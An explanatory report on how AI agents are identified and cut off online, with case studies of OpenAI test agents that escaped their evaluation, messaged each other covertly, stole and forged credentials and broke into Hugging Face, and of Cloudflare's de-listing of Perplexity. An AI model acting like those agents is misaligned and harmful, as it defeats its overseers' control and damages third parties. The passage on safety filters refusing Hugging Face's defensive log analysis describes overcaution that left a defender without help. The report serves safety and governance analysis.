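# Who can cut off AI agents: verification chokepoints as a safety tool and as a concentration of power

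## How an AI agent is identified and how it can be cut off

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions online, such as browsing, buying or running code. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers the person typing to it, an agent deals directly with other people's websites, whose owners increasingly want to know whose agent is visiting. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, put the share of web requests made by machines of all kinds at 57.4 per cent.

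Companies and standards bodies are building ways for agents to prove whom they belong to. Whoever checks that proof can also reject it, so an identification system can also be used to cut agents off. A few widely used checkpoints could stop a dangerous agent within minutes, but they could just as quickly shut a lawful business or speaker out of much of the internet. Domain registrars, payment companies and spam blocklist operators have had comparable powers for years.

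The operator is the company or person that runs an agent and is responsible for it, and the user is the person the agent acts for. For example, OpenAI operates the ChatGPT agent, and its customers are the users. An agent credential is digital proof of which operator or user an agent belongs to, usually a cryptographic signature. A verification intermediary is a body between agents and websites that checks agents' credentials or behavior and reports or enforces the result. It becomes a verification chokepoint when so many sites rely on it that an agent it refuses cannot easily go around it.

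### One request, from agent to website

Every browser or bot sends websites a line of text, the user-agent header, that names its software, but anyone can put any name there. Sites also check the name against lists of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network, but these lists are unreliable too. Cloudflare, a company whose servers stand in front of many websites and filter their traffic, pointed out in 2025 that several users or even companies can share one address, and that addresses change as cloud providers rearrange their machines. An operator could instead agree on a separate password with every site, but that is unworkable for an agent that may visit any site.

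Cloudflare proposed signatures as the remedy, under the name Web Bot Auth. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, now has a working group on it. The group's current draft is by an engineer at Cloudflare and one at Google: Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to order a kettle. Under the draft, the request travels like this:

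1. In advance, the operator generates a pair of keys. The private key, which it keeps secret, makes signatures. The public key lets anybody check them. The operator publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file on a web domain that it controls.
2. The agent writes its request to the shop and signs it with the private key. Three extra lines go with the request. One gives the address of the directory. Another lists what the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires and which key made it. The last holds the signature itself.
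3. The shop's server fetches the directory, or uses a copy it saved earlier, finds the key and checks the signature.
4. The check comes out as verified, invalid or unverified, the last being for cases where the server could not get hold of the key. What happens next is the shop's own decision.

The shop can leave step 3 to a proxy, a server that receives the site's traffic first. Meunier and Major note that this saves the site work and lets many sites share one store of saved keys. The protocol doesn't require an intermediary. But a small shop that already pays Cloudflare to filter its traffic has little reason to run a second check of its own, so a chokepoint can form through convenience, without anyone planning it.

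### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that the signer holds a key from the directory at the stated address, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anybody authorised the order. It may not cover the order either, because the minimum signature covers only the site's name and the directory's address. Someone who captures such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and warn that the body of the request, which might hold the number of kettles, is not covered unless the operator adds a digest of it.

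The user is not identified either. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, puts authentication of the end user out of scope. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that servers therefore see the intermediary but no longer see the person behind it. A shop that blocks a popular agent because of one abusive customer also blocks everyone else who uses it. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that a partial fix appeared in November 2026. It is a hashed user ID, a code that stands for one account and lets a site act against that account alone.

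*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that verifying an agent's identity also cannot guarantee how it will behave, because the same model can respond differently to the same input and many copies of it can run at once. The paper cites figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. A shared key may identify a whole department rather than a particular agent.

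The largest safety gap is that signing is voluntary. An agent can send requests without a signature, and Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. They write that the protocol targets "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

### Revocation, blocking and de-listing

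People use these words loosely, but they describe different acts by different parties.

Revocation means declaring a credential no longer valid, so that everyone who checks it will refuse it. Web Bot Auth has no such function. An operator whose key has leaked can delete it from the directory, but each site keeps accepting the key until its saved copy of the directory expires. In the draft's sample directory, that takes up to 86,400 seconds (one day), and the protocol has no way to warn sites sooner. Deletion helps an honest operator whose key was stolen, but only whoever controls the directory can delete a key, so outsiders cannot use it to revoke a hostile operator's key.

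Blocking means refusing an agent's traffic, whether or not its credential is still valid. A site or its proxy can do this immediately on its own machines, and can use a blocklist (a shared list of parties to refuse) or an allowlist (a list of parties to admit). Blocking an agent that was doing nothing wrong is called a false block.

De-listing means removing an agent from a list of approved agents. Cloudflare keeps such a list, and operators apply to join it by filling in a form. Lee's *The age of agents* named the ChatGPT agent among the first that Cloudflare would class as "signed agents". A de-listed agent loses favourable treatment but may still be able to access sites. How much it loses depends on how sites treat unlisted agents. If they turn all of them away, de-listing has the same effect as blocking.

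An accident can have the same effect as any of these. If an operator's directory goes offline, all sites whose saved copies expire during the outage lose the ability to verify its agents. This is a correlated failure, in which many parties fail at once because they depend on the same thing. Meunier and Major therefore forbid sites to discard a saved key merely because the directory is unreachable; otherwise an outage would work as a mass revocation. A site that cannot verify requests must still choose whether to fail open and let everyone through, or fail closed and let no one through.

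### Six places to cut an agent off

An agent's work depends on a chain of suppliers, and most of them can refuse it.

| Cut-off point | Who decides | How far the refusal reaches | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's account | The company that supplies the AI model | Everything the agent does with that model, on every site | Another provider, or a downloadable model on the operator's own machines |
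| Credential issuer | The operator itself or an outside issuer | Every service that relies on the credential, once old copies and passes expire | A new credential, a shared key, or none |
| Registry (a list of known agents with their keys, operators and status) | The keeper of the list | Sites that consult the list | A new identity, or sites that ignore the list |
| Network provider | The provider, or each customer through its settings | Up to every site behind that provider | Sites on other networks, or traffic that passes for a person's browser |
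| Payment system | A bank, card company or wallet provider | Purchases through that system | Another means of payment, and anything free |
| Destination site | The site's owner | One site | Every other site |

The model provider can cut off an agent most completely, because an agent cannot act without a model. This is also the cutoff that a determined operator can escape permanently, by running a downloaded model that requires no provider account.

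Cutting off an agent's credentials is often not instant. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, offers businesses what it calls a kill switch for AI agents. An administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its passes. The agent then cannot get new passes, but those it already holds stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them separately. Suspicious behaviour does not trigger the switch, so a company that wants a fast response has to set up its own alerts and have someone ready to act on them.

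Registries are the least developed chokepoint. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a proposal that accompanies Web Bot Auth, describes a card on which an operator states its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Several registries could coexist, so an agent removed from one might remain on another.

Site owners already block some agents. According to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report, Amazon deliberately blocks Meta's agent Muse from its shop. Other sites, even that of Walmart, a partner, stop agents unintentionally with prompts that check whether a visitor is human, which looks the same to the user as a deliberate block.

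One company may control several of the six points that the table lists separately. Cloudflare helped write the signing protocol, checks signatures for its customers and keeps a list of approved agents. In August it also announced wallets that will give agents a means of payment and a verifiable identity (Cloudflare, 2026). An operator in a dispute with one such company could then be refused at several points, and the workarounds in the table's last column would all become more limited at the same time.

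### The case for a switch

The fullest arguments for such controls come from two papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session. The ID would hold a unique identifier and link to information such as past incidents. It would be much more specific than a Web Bot Auth signature, which can cover every session an operator runs.

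In one of their scenarios, a user leaves an agent running to gather recommendations from shops, search engines and discussion forums, and it shows its ID to each. The agent then malfunctions, by chance or through a prompt injection (hidden text that hijacks an agent). It spams the forums, overloads services with malformed requests and attacks other agents, and the user does not notice. Each service that notices the problem refuses further contact and reports the ID to the operator. After several complaints about the same ID, the operator investigates and may shut the agent down.

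Without IDs, a service could cancel an agent's access token or block its IP address, but this would protect only that service. The agent can move on to services that have no record of it, and nobody can tell that ten complaints from ten places concern the same agent. An ID lets one service act on another's judgement about the agent.

Chan and colleagues were candid about the weak points. They did not know how much damage such disruption would do, and they noted that the operator might not respond. The second doubt matters more, since the scenario relies on an operator who wants the agent stopped. They also listed difficulties with IDs in general:

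- People who run agents themselves have no company to issue an ID.
- Someone can lend an ID, or pass on what it was used to buy.
- A forged ID could bring accusations against an innocent user who lacks the means to answer them.
- Records of an ID's activity could expose the person behind it.
- Agents without IDs could end up so disadvantaged that users have no real choice about having one.

They recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, in which services would slow down agents without an ID but still let them in.

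*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument for controlling agents from the outside. Most safety research tries to change the agent itself, for example through training, which the paper compares to teaching people to drive. Roads also have traffic lights and speed cameras, which work on good and bad drivers alike. The paper argues that agents will need an equivalent, because an agent does harm only by interacting with something, so restricting its interactions restricts the harm. In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan said that an agent that sets out to scam people has no effect on the world if everyone refuses to deal with it. He suggested that sites could enforce this refusal by using anti-bot software to block every agent that fails to present a valid ID. This would close the gap that voluntary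 signing leaves open, but all agents would then need an ID to enter, not just those under suspicion.

The 2025 paper describes several tools that could be used to cut off agents. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it. Certification lets an auditor vouch for an agent's properties and later withdraw the certificate. Agent channels give agents a separate entrance to a service. If a worm (malicious text that copies itself from agent to agent) began to spread, the service could close that entrance without shutting out humans, but this would also cut off every lawful agent using the service.

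Chan and colleagues again raise many of the objections to their own proposals. A channel that few agents use would miss most incidents, and IDs help only where others recognise them, whereas tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions are useful even with few adopters. Thieves can steal IDs, and certifiers can be incompetent or captured. The paper cites TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and evidence that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. A dominant firm could refuse to recognise its rivals' IDs. A flawed system can also be hard to replace once everyone depends on it, as with BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other where to send traffic. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country brought it down worldwide through BGP, and networks have still been slow to adopt a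 version that can be verified.

### The case against it

Opponents of such a switch accept nearly all of this, but argue that the properties that make it protective also give its holder power over trade and speech. A switch protects people to the extent that it reaches most sites, acts fast and can't be bypassed. A scam agent, a price-comparison agent and a reporter's research agent all need pages to load, so blocking page loads stops all three. Acting fast leaves little time to gather evidence, and if the switch can't be bypassed, the victim of a false block can only ask the holder to reconsider. Once the switch exists, others will find uses for it beyond its original purpose, a process known as function creep. Chan and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2024, when they wrote that governments could try to enforce rules on particular instances or force operators to reveal their users.

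Using signatures to turn visitors away seems defensible for a single shop, because site owners have always been free to refuse visitors and a signature only identifies them more reliably. This defence is much less convincing when thousands of sites leave the decision to one intermediary, because one judgement then applies across all of them.

A *DRAFT Charter* for the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group stated that the architecture should not introduce any new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The approved text is softer and asks the group to take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks". The group also left the tracking of reputation out of its scope, and the protocol gives sites no way to share their opinions of an agent, so the standard itself does not become a blocklist. But the safety argument depends on one site's refusal reaching other sites, and that job falls to whichever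 private intermediaries take it up.

### A simple model of the trade-off

A little arithmetic shows what each side is arguing over. Let *r* be the number of harmful actions an agent takes per minute, *T* the minutes until someone cuts it off, *c* the share of its targets that the cut-off covers, and *D* the minutes it would otherwise run. Total harm is then

H = r[T + (1 − c)(D − T)]

Every action the agent takes succeeds until the cut-off, and after that only actions against targets the block doesn't cover succeed. The formula assumes that the agent spreads its actions evenly over its targets and that a block always works on the targets it covers.

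Consider a hypothetical agent that would perform 100 harmful actions a minute for a day, or 144,000 in total. Cutting it off from a fifth of its targets after 41 minutes reduces the total only to about 116,000, while cutting it off from nine tenths reduces it to about 18,100. Speed matters less in this example. At nine-tenths coverage, acting after one minute instead of 41 prevents a further 3,600 actions. But if the only remedy is to delete a key, and sites keep their saved copies for a full day as in the sample directory, *T* can equal *D*, and the cut-off then prevents none of the harmful actions.

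The formula also doesn't account for the fact that a capable agent would try other targets when blocked. If it can try up to ten randomly chosen targets for each action without losing time, the action fails only if all ten are covered, so *c* in the formula becomes *c* to the tenth power.

| Share of targets covered (cut-off at 41 minutes) | Harmful actions, agent stays put | Harmful actions, agent tries up to ten targets |
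|---|---|---|
| 20% | 116,020 | about 144,000 |
| 90% | 18,090 | about 95,200 |
| 99% | 5,499 | about 17,500 |

If an agent moves to another target when it is blocked, a cutoff that covers a fifth of targets has almost no benefit. Most of the benefit comes as coverage rises from 90 to 99 per cent. Anyone who builds a cutoff for safety therefore has a reason to bring in the last few sites that still decide for themselves which agents to block.

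The share of sites covered, *c*, also determines how much work an honest agent loses when it is blocked by mistake. An agent that performs *v* useful actions a minute and waits *F* minutes for someone to lift the block loses *vcF* actions. At ten actions a minute and a wait of three days, it loses 8,640 actions if a fifth of sites are covered and 38,880 if nine tenths are. The loss grows in proportion to coverage, but the holder of the switch can reduce it by shortening *F*. This doesn't weaken the switch against harmful agents, provided that whoever reviews the block can tell them from honest ones.

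## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026: what a shared switch could have stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July, but neither company knew whose agents were responsible until 20 July. This is a favourable case for a shared switch because OpenAI, like the operator in Chan and colleagues' scenario, wanted the agents stopped once it understood what they were doing.

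OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with many of its usual safeguards off to measure what its models could do. Agents that it meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages, and many then searched Hugging Face for material about the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

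Their access had limits. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One of these agents had taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they flagged every removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation, so the times below for OpenAI's response rest on the company's account, although it hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to help validate the key findings.

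### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. According to its technical report, published on 26 August, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

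On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal software service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and within a day, just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

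The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own reconstruction, reports that several of the company's security tools produced alerts, but it failed to connect them or raise their priority. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after the first theft. The security team had already cut network access by then. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

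The defenders may not have been the only reason the agents' activity ended. The reconstruction shows 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs, including those of all the central coordinators they identified, had ended by the morning of the 12th. The agents had also found little that helped them with the test.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not know which model powered the agents, or whether it was a hosted model or a downloadable one. It had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, working from a talk by OpenAI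 staff, puts this contact on 16 July, but the technical report says 17 July.)

OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about unusual activity on its own network. Staff began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. At that point OpenAI still saw no link to Hugging Face.

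The link emerged on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept in an account at an outside storage service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility the next day.

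### Who could withdraw what

The agents used credentials belonging to several parties, and each party could cancel only its own.

| What the agents relied on | Who could withdraw it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face users' access tokens, exposed online | Hugging Face or the users | Agents shared 14 on 10 July; Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens on 16 July |
| Hugging Face's internal credentials | Hugging Face | Agents took them from 11 July; by 16 July Hugging Face had replaced those it knew were affected |
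| Administrator access to OpenAI's internal software service | OpenAI | Gained 26 June, withdrawn 5 July; regained 13 July, withdrawn from 20 July |
| Account at the outside storage service | The account's owner or the service | In use by 9 July; OpenAI began arranging removal of the agents' public files after the 19 July alert |
| Computing that ran the agents | OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, eight and a half days after the first theft from Hugging Face |

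Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but it could not stop them elsewhere. Even removing them was hard because they rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. After 13 July, OpenAI's agents continued attacking OpenAI's own network for six more days.

OpenAI could stop the agents everywhere at once, since they ran on its computers, but it didn't know it needed to. Shutting them down also took time. On 23 July, the company reported that it had shut down all work using the family of experimental models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version.

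### What an alert channel could have added

A verification intermediary might have passed Hugging Face's evidence to OpenAI, which could shut the agents off. The best argument for such an intermediary is the server name in that evidence. If Hugging Face had sent the name to a channel that compares such reports with operators' own records, the channel could have automatically alerted OpenAI to a match. A match on 11 July might have stopped the agents during the attack, and one on 13 July would have identified their operator a week earlier.

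OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found the name. Hugging Face still called the model unknown on 16 July, so presumably it had either not found the name by then or not recognised what it meant. A channel would have helped only in the second case. To recover evidence, Hugging Face also had to retrieve logs from a third party's compromised machine, which the agents had used as a base, and decipher what the agents had encrypted, according to its account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

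The two companies were already discussing the attack on 17 July. OpenAI asked whether it was a victim, apparently without suspecting that it was the source. A general warning about agents of unknown origin would probably have met the same response. It would have been more useful to list the accounts and servers involved and ask every operator to search its logs for them. OpenAI identified one of those accounts, the storage account, only after its own alert on 19 July.

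A body running that kind of exchange would not be a chokepoint, because it could pass on account and server names without having the power to refuse anyone's traffic. Each recipient would decide what to do, and the exchange would still depend on recipients checking the information they received.

The attack on Hugging Face's systems was over by the time the company went public, so faster attribution after that could not have reduced the damage there. It could have prevented some of what followed. On 19 July, agents running a different experimental model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access at OpenAI. Other companies could also have learned sooner that accounts on their services had been accessed. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would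 continue notifying service owners. In the harm model's terms, an alert on 16 July would have shortened *T* for these remaining targets but not for Hugging Face.

### Why an identity check would have missed them

The agents entered Hugging Face with stolen credentials, so their requests appeared to come from the people who owned the accounts. Signing is voluntary, and the agents had no reason to add a signature identifying them as OpenAI's. An identity check stops an agent only if the agent has to identify itself to get what it wants.

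Chan's stricter suggestion, that sites refuse every agent without a valid ID, would have put another obstacle in the agents' way. It would also have blocked any developer's script that had no ID, on a platform built for developers. The agents might still have gotten past it. During the incident they obtained signing keys at both companies and used them to forge credentials that the companies' systems accepted, so they could plausibly have stolen the key behind an agent credential too.

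A credential check could even have pointed to the wrong party. Much of the attack came through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. If that application had held its own credential and the agents had used it, the check would have pointed to the customer, who was also a victim. A fast shared switch could then have cut that customer off from many sites within minutes, while the agents continued from somewhere else.

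Even if an intermediary had learned on 11 July that the agents were OpenAI's, it would still have had to decide what to refuse. Rejecting OpenAI's keys would have blocked the ChatGPT agent for its ordinary users but not the unsigned test agents. IDs for individual agents would allow a narrower block, but these agents shared credentials and methods, so blocking them one at a time would have left hundreds with the same tools. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

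When Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models during the incident, the providers' safety filters rejected its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines. This resembles a false block, although the filters responded to the content of the requests and had no reliable way to identify the sender as a defender. An identity check could have helped here by allowing Hugging Face's requests through. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security teams.

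### Stopping the agents at the source

OpenAI argues that better internal monitoring would have caught the agents sooner. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, interprets the technical report as showing that the monitoring in place was inadequate.

OpenAI had not applied some of the safeguards from its public products to these tests. Its filters for dangerous hacking would have flagged the models' output in the evaluation as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions before they are carried out would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. Because the assigned task was itself hacking, the filters would also have flagged agents that stayed inside the test, so they would have been a poor way to detect the ones that left it. The reviewing model seems more relevant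 because it can block an action before it happens.

OpenAI says the monitoring it had deployed by the time of the report, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff had then taken five and a half hours to start stopping the runs, as they did on 19 July, they could have done so before any harm to Hugging Face. Hugging Face itself could not have alerted OpenAI that early. But OpenAI had improved its detection of such behaviour after studying the incident, so success on this case is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch an attack that looks different.

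An alert also has to lead to action. On 27 June, one reached the right people, who found the right evaluation but let it continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. A mistaken pause interrupts an experiment, which does much less harm than wrongly refusing a business across thousands of websites.

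An outside switch would have the advantage of not relying on OpenAI's judgement. But in June the evidence was inside OpenAI's research network, where no website or intermediary could see it. An outsider would have needed access to the company's internal alerts and the authority to halt its tests, powers closer to an inspector's than a registry's. Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone was a "losing battle" as agents improve, and called for rules that apply to all developers.

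Monitoring by the operator doesn't protect victims if the operator wants the attack to succeed. OpenAI expects hostile groups to adopt similar collectives of agents soon. Someone running a downloaded model could leave out the monitor or ignore its alerts. Victims would then have to rely on their own defences and on whichever suppliers the attackers still needed, such as hosting companies and storage services. Those suppliers could close the attackers' accounts without knowing who owned the agents, if someone told them which accounts to close.

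## Cloudflare's Verified bots programme and the removal of Perplexity

Cloudflare handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, according to PPC Land (2026). It keeps a list of approved bots and agents, which it calls Verified bots. In August 2025 it removed Perplexity, a company that runs an AI answer engine, from the list after concluding that Perplexity had disguised its software to enter sites that had refused it access. Perplexity denied this the same day and accused Cloudflare of acting as a gatekeeper. Unlike the Hugging Face break-in, this case involves an operator that contested the decision to cut it off.

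### Getting onto the list and falling off it

Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, gives three criteria for keeping the label: an operator must identify its bot accurately and securely, do only what it has said it will do, and refrain from abuse. Cloudflare's current documentation, *Verified bots* (2026), combines these into two criteria, honest self-identification and non-abusive behaviour. Non-abusive behaviour includes keeping to a reasonable request rate and obeying robots.txt, a text file that lists which bots may fetch which pages of a site but does not block bots that ignore it.

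A bot can prove its identity with a Web Bot Auth signature, which Cloudflare has accepted since July 2025. It can also use a published list of IP addresses together with a stable user-agent name, or reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name for an IP address. An older version of the rules, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, also required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that the bot would appear in Cloudflare's sampled data. A new agent therefore needed substantial traffic to get the approval that would have helped it build that traffic. The current documentation lists no such minimum.

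On the application form, operators also state what their bot does, how it uses the pages it reads and who decides to send its requests. Cloudflare classes a search company that crawls the web (fetches pages in bulk) for its own index as a "direct" operator, and a service whose agents many different people can send out as an "intermediary". It used to class such services separately as signed agents, which Lee introduced as an extension of the Verified programme. Cloudflare merged signed agents into the programme on 1 July 2026.

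Until August 2026, Cloudflare staff checked every application by hand. In *BotBase for Operators*, Cloudflare's announcement of 28 August 2026, Laxman explained that yearly submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023 and that software now makes the first checks. The software looks for duplicates of bots already in the directory, checks that the user-agent pattern is specific enough not to overlap with another bot's, and tests the claimed proof of identity. A bot that passes can enter the directory right away. If a bot fails, the software flags the problem and sends the application to staff. These checks cover only identification, because a bot's conduct can't be observed until it starts visiting sites.

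Cloudflare removes a bot from its "global allowlist" for breaching any requirement. The documentation's examples of breaches include traffic that doesn't match the declared purpose and AI crawlers that ignore a site's requested delay between visits. Cloudflare can also remove a bot because an attacker has taken over its addresses or because its operator has left a vulnerability unpatched. Removing a hijacked service quickly makes sense, but its honest operator then needs to be able to restore it quickly, and the documentation describes neither a notice of removal nor a procedure for restoration.

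### What the status is worth

For years Cloudflare's default bot settings exempted Verified bots on all of its plans. *Cloudflare Verified Bot status*, a request on the feedback site of the monitoring service Uptime.com, describes what happens without the exemption. Uptime.com sends automated probes to its customers' websites to check that they are working. Cloudflare's standard bot rules block the probes or give them a test they can't solve, so the customer is falsely told that the site is down. To prevent this, each customer has to maintain a list of 322 addresses, add a secret code to every check and write exceptions to the blocking rules. A single decision by Cloudflare to verify Uptime.com would make all of that work unnecessary.

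The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* (2026) reports that, since July 2026, Verified bots no longer get through automatically, because access now also depends on what a bot is for. Site owners set separate rules for search bots, agents that act for a user, and bots that collect training data. They can allow search bots and agents, block them on pages with adverts, or block them everywhere. PPC Land adds that bots without Verified status stay blocked by default under these rules, so a bot needs both the status and a site owner who allows its category.

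Site owners can change these settings, but Cloudflare chooses the defaults. In July 2026 it announced that from 15 September it would block agents and training bots by default on pages with adverts, reasoning that adverts signal a wish for human visitors. According to PPC Land, the default would apply to domains newly joining Cloudflare. A shopping agent would then have lost access to ad-supported product reviews on any newly joined site whose owner left the setting alone. On 21 August, Lee announced milder defaults instead in *Say it once*.

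| Kind of bot | July plan for pages with adverts | August revision for new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Allow | No restriction |
| Agent | Block | No restriction announced |
| Training | Block | "Disallow" if the owner declares advertising income, otherwise no restriction |

The "Disallow" setting adds a refusal of AI training to the site's robots.txt but still lets cooperating crawlers index the site for search. Cloudflare seems to have dropped the planned default against agents before it took effect, although PPC Land was still reporting the July version a week after Lee's announcement.

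### The test of August 2025

The Perplexity case began with complaints from Cloudflare's customers. They had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules to block both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. They could see that the rules were blocking these bots, but Perplexity could still access their content. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how the company investigated.

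Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that could not be found through public links. It gave each one a robots.txt file forbidding all bots and firewall rules that blocked Perplexity's declared bots. It then asked Perplexity about the domains, and Perplexity answered with details of their content.

Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared bot, requests arrived labelled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and the addresses and networks changed in response to blocks. Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to fingerprint this traffic and found it across tens of thousands of domains. It estimated 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones.

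Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's bot read the robots.txt file and stopped. When Cloudflare lifted that restriction and showed a block page instead, the bot stopped again, and no other bot came in its place. This shows that such a service can comply when a site refuses access.

Cloudflare then de-listed Perplexity as a Verified bot and added the fingerprint to a ready-made rule for blocking AI crawlers, which all customers can use, including those on free plans. Only the rule applied to the disguised traffic. De-listing penalised Perplexity for evasion by removing the favourable treatment of its openly identified bots, even on sites that had never objected to them. Cloudflare says that customers already blocking bots through its paid bot-management product were protected from the disguised traffic before either change.

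When a block did succeed, Perplexity gave a less specific answer drawn from other sources, including other websites. This switch to other sources is the displacement that weakened the cut-off in the harm model. Blocking a fifth of the web does little to stop an answer engine from explaining a widely covered event, but it can protect an article that exists in only one place.

Cloudflare's post mentions no warning to Perplexity before the de-listing and sets no conditions for its return.

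### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity mainly argued that Cloudflare had misunderstood how Perplexity's assistant works. A crawler gathers pages in advance to build an index, whereas Perplexity said its assistant fetches a page only when a user's question requires it and immediately uses the content to answer. Information Age's *Perplexity accused of stealth crawling websites* also reports that Perplexity said it neither stores this content nor trains its models on it. On this view, the assistant does the job of the user's browser, so a site that admits the user has no reason to block the assistant.

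Perplexity also disputed the traffic figures, saying that the 3 to 6 million daily requests Cloudflare attributed to it came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity admitted to using BrowserBase occasionally for specialised tasks, but put this at under 45,000 requests a day, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. In the statement reproduced by Daring Fireball (2025), Perplexity complained that Cloudflare had obscured its method and declined to answer questions. It said that Cloudflare either wanted publicity or had failed at basic traffic analysis.

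iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* quotes Perplexity's argument that a company that can't tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper should not decide which web traffic is legitimate. Perplexity also warned that the reasoning used against its assistant would condemn email programs and web browsers. *Debating The Open Internet* (Harrison, 2025) quotes its prediction of a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether infrastructure companies have approved a person's tools.

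### What the evidence settles

The two companies' traffic figures differ by a factor of roughly 67 to 133, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is closer to the truth. Cloudflare described its fingerprint only in general terms, and Perplexity's total is its own count. Cloudflare might have made an honest mistake. If many of BrowserBase's customers identify as the same version of Chrome, a fingerprint built from one customer's traffic might also match traffic from the others.

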